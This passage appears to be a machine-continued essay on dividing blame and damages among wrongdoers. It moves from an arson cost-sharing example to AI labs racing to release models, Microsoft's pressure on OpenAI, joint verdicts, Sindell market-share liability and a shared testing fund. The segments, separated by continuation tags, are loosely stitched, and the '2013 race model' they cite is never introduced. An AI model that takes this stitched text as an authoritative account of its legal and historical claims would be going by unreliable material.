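Suppose it costs $300,000 to rebuild Tony's house. If Alice and Helen are equally at fault, each should pay $150,000. If a third arsonist is equally at fault, each share falls to $100,000, but Alice is no less to blame, because blame depends on how far her conduct fell short of what she owed to Tony. The cost is a fixed sum, so the shares have to add up to exactly that amount, or Tony would either lose money or make a profit.

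Causal contributions don't have to sum to 100%. In the main example from the 2013 race model, the leader, the follower and a safety floor could each have reduced the risk. Because these reductions overlap, they add up to more than twice the risk that could have been removed.

Another party's conduct can reduce a company's blame only if it changes what the company knew or could reasonably do. In January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive pressed OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT soon. That pressure may partly excuse OpenAI if it left the company with fewer options, but OpenAI is not less to blame just because Microsoft is also guilty.

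Courts can decide what a victim may collect separately from how the defendants share the cost. The Supreme Court of Delaware upheld a joint verdict, which generally lets a victim collect the full damages from either defendant, but only once. The defendants may then dispute how to divide the damages between them. In *Sindell*, the California court let the victim recover from drug makers according to their market shares. That method would suit an AI race badly, because a company's share of sales is a poor measure of how careless it was.

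The cost of testing is fixed, so if the follower withholds its $40 million from the testing fund, the others have to pay more or some tests won't happen. The leader could fairly complain about covering the difference and try to recover the money later, but the follower's refusal wouldn't justify releasing an untested model.
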